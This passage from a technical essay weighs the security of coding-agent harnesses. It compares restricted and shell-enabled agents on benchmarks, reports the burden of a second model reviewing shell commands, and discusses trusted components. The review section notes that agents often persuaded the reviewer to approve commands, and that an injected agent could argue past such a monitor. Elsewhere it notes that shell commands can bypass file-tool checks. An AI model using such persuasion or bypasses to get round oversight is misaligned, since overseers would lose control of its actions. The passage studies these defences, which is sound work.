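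Even the loss of about five tasks without the shell could partly be luck. Setting aside the possible missing task, if every task on which the two versions differed favoured the shell, an exact paired test would give a *p*-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in passing attempts makes a real loss more likely, though attempts at the same task aren't independent.

### Restricted authority or an untuned harness

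The restricted version of L3M solved less than half as many tasks as Claude Code. It would be a mistake to count all of that gap, 32.5 percentage points, as the cost of restricting authority. About 14.7 points separate the two versions of L3M, which differ in the tools they offer. The other 17.8 points separate L3M with a shell from Claude Code, and there are several possible reasons for them:

- Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned L3M's prompts, tool descriptions or context management against any benchmark, as developers of commercial harnesses do.
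- L3M's shell had no network access, while Claude Code's did. Claude Code could therefore download packages or look things up, so restricted authority may explain part of this gap too.
- The researchers chose tasks that Claude Code had finished in a median time of an hour or less in a public run. This leaves out tasks on which Claude Code tends to be slow, which may favour it.

L3M used about 7.7 million tokens per passing attempt with or without a shell, while Claude Code used 4.4 million for almost the same number of model calls. The extra tokens therefore come from L3M's general design, not from the lack of a shell.

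The 14.7 points may also overstate how much restriction would lower the score of a well-tuned harness. A model without a shell depends entirely on the harness's own tools, so poor descriptions of those tools do more harm. Performance also depends on which harness a model was trained on. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a method for training a model inside an existing harness, which improved one model by 22.6 points under Codex but by only 0.6 under the model's own harness. Eisenach and colleagues don't report that anyone had trained Claude Opus 5 to work with L3M's restricted tools.

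Liu and Han's experiment with Claude Code gives some idea of how much a restriction lowers performance in a tuned harness. They ran the same model, Claude Opus 5, on their 45 hardest tasks with the shell turned off. The model could still read and edit files, but it couldn't run the project's tests. It solved 34 tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in each of three ordinary runs. It also wrote about twice as much reasoning per task, perhaps to make up for being unable to test its changes.

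Repairing code may need a shell less than Terminal-Bench tasks do, since the result is an edited file. Fixing issue 412 is also a code repair, so the smaller loss may be a better guide for the developer. But that result comes from one run on an old benchmark, and a model that remembers a published fix has little need to test it. A restricted agent would probably lose more on new bugs.

Turning off the shell also leaves the agent with a good deal of authority. Claude Code's file tools still run with the developer's full authority, and L3M's restricted version could still push or fetch web pages if its tokens allowed it. These experiments measure how much removing particular tools hurts benchmark results, and a particular security policy could hurt them more or less.

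### The cost of reviewing shell calls

L3M can also keep the shell and have a second model review each command. In this experiment the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than the agent's. With review, each attempt used roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens. The increases per *passing* attempt, which can be calculated from the table, are somewhat larger.

Review made no clear difference to the success rate. The versions with review solved 40.5% and 43.2% of the tasks, compared with 41.7% without it.

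Eisenach and colleagues describe what happened to the reviewed commands:

- The reviewer called about two thirds of them safe immediately.
- When it objected and the agent defended the command, the second round ended with a verdict of "safe" about nine times in ten.
- The agent switched to a safer tool in about 6% of cases and withdrew the command in another 2%.
- The two models still disagreed in 2.4% of cases, which would normally go to a person.

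Each reviewed command added about 2.6 model calls, so a passing attempt probably included about 18 reviewed commands. At that rate, a person would have to settle a dispute about once every two attempts. That is far less work than approving each command, and Eisenach and colleagues note that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests anyway.

The tasks contained no deliberate attacks, so the experiment measures the burden of review but not how much harm it prevents. The agent often succeeded in defending its commands to the reviewer, which is a good result if the reviewer had often misunderstood harmless commands. But a model that follows an injected instruction can also write a persuasive explanation, and this experiment can't show whether the reviewer would resist it. The 2.4% figure might also change under attack.

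### The case for large harnesses

Much of the code in a large harness deals with agents that run out of context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once), stop halfway through a task or confuse their users. mini-SWE-agent handles few of these problems. For instance, it never shortens the conversation, so a long task can exceed the context window.

This matters most when the window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a window of 20,480 tokens. The changed configuration raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. With a wide window, the results on this benchmark were close. (Claude Code's fixed instructions alone would fill most of the small window.)

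In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Context management helped most when the context window was small, mainly by preventing the agent from running out of space. A more elaborate feature let the models recover text that the harness had removed, but it did not improve accuracy because they rarely used it. A reviewer could reasonably ask the developers to delete that feature.

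Separate tools for reading and editing files helped models that were weak at using a shell, while stronger models did well with a shell alone and cost less. But Fan and colleagues' file tools also enforced safety checks, such as refusing to edit a file that the model had not read. A shell command can bypass that check, so a shell-only interface can be harder to control even though it is cheaper to run.

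In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent failed 11 of its 45 hard tasks by running out of space. The other two harnesses had solved only three of those 11 tasks between them, so the model would probably have failed most of them anyway.

The evidence for recovery features is also mixed. When a limit cut off Qwen3.8-27B's reply on the larger set of tasks, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one of its runs ended at the limit. OpenCode did not, and it failed 33 of the 34 tasks that ended at the limit. However, when Liu and Han added Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode and reran 41 affected tasks, the average success rate rose only from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance.

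Benchmarks are a poor measure of usability, which is the purpose of much of the code in commercial harnesses. A person may need to follow the agent's work, interrupt it or undo an edit. Vats and Golev argue that people should consider token use and waiting time when choosing a harness, because an agent that spends turns doing nothing keeps its user waiting. A small harness can be easier to use in some ways. The SWE-agent team points out that mistakes are easier to trace in mini-SWE-agent because its record contains exactly the messages sent to the model.

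These are good reasons to write more code, but most of that code doesn't need authority. For example, Liu and Han ran Claude Code inside containers that could connect only to the model and, for some models, to a server with software packages. Under these conditions, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks. If the container held no key to the hosting site, Claude Code would be outside the TCB for the developer's push policy, as her harness was when she used the push server.

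A designer can also separate the parts of a harness. Code that shortens the conversation takes and returns text, so it can run in a process with no access to files or the network. If it fails, it may give the model misleading text, but the design already assumes that the model may request anything. L3M achieves a similar separation within one process.

Some of the code added for convenience must still be trusted, including the code that displays approval requests. The conversation may contain passwords, so under a secrecy policy, the code that shortens it is harmless only if a trusted component checks outgoing data afterwards.

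Recovery code needs care because it can repeat an action. L3M records each action before starting it so that it can resume after a crash. But if the crash comes after the action and before L3M records the result, the record doesn't show whether the action took place. Repeating the action is harmless if it only pushes the same branch again, but not if it pays the same bill twice. A policy against double payment therefore needs a trusted payment tool that detects repeated requests, even if the recovery code has little authority.
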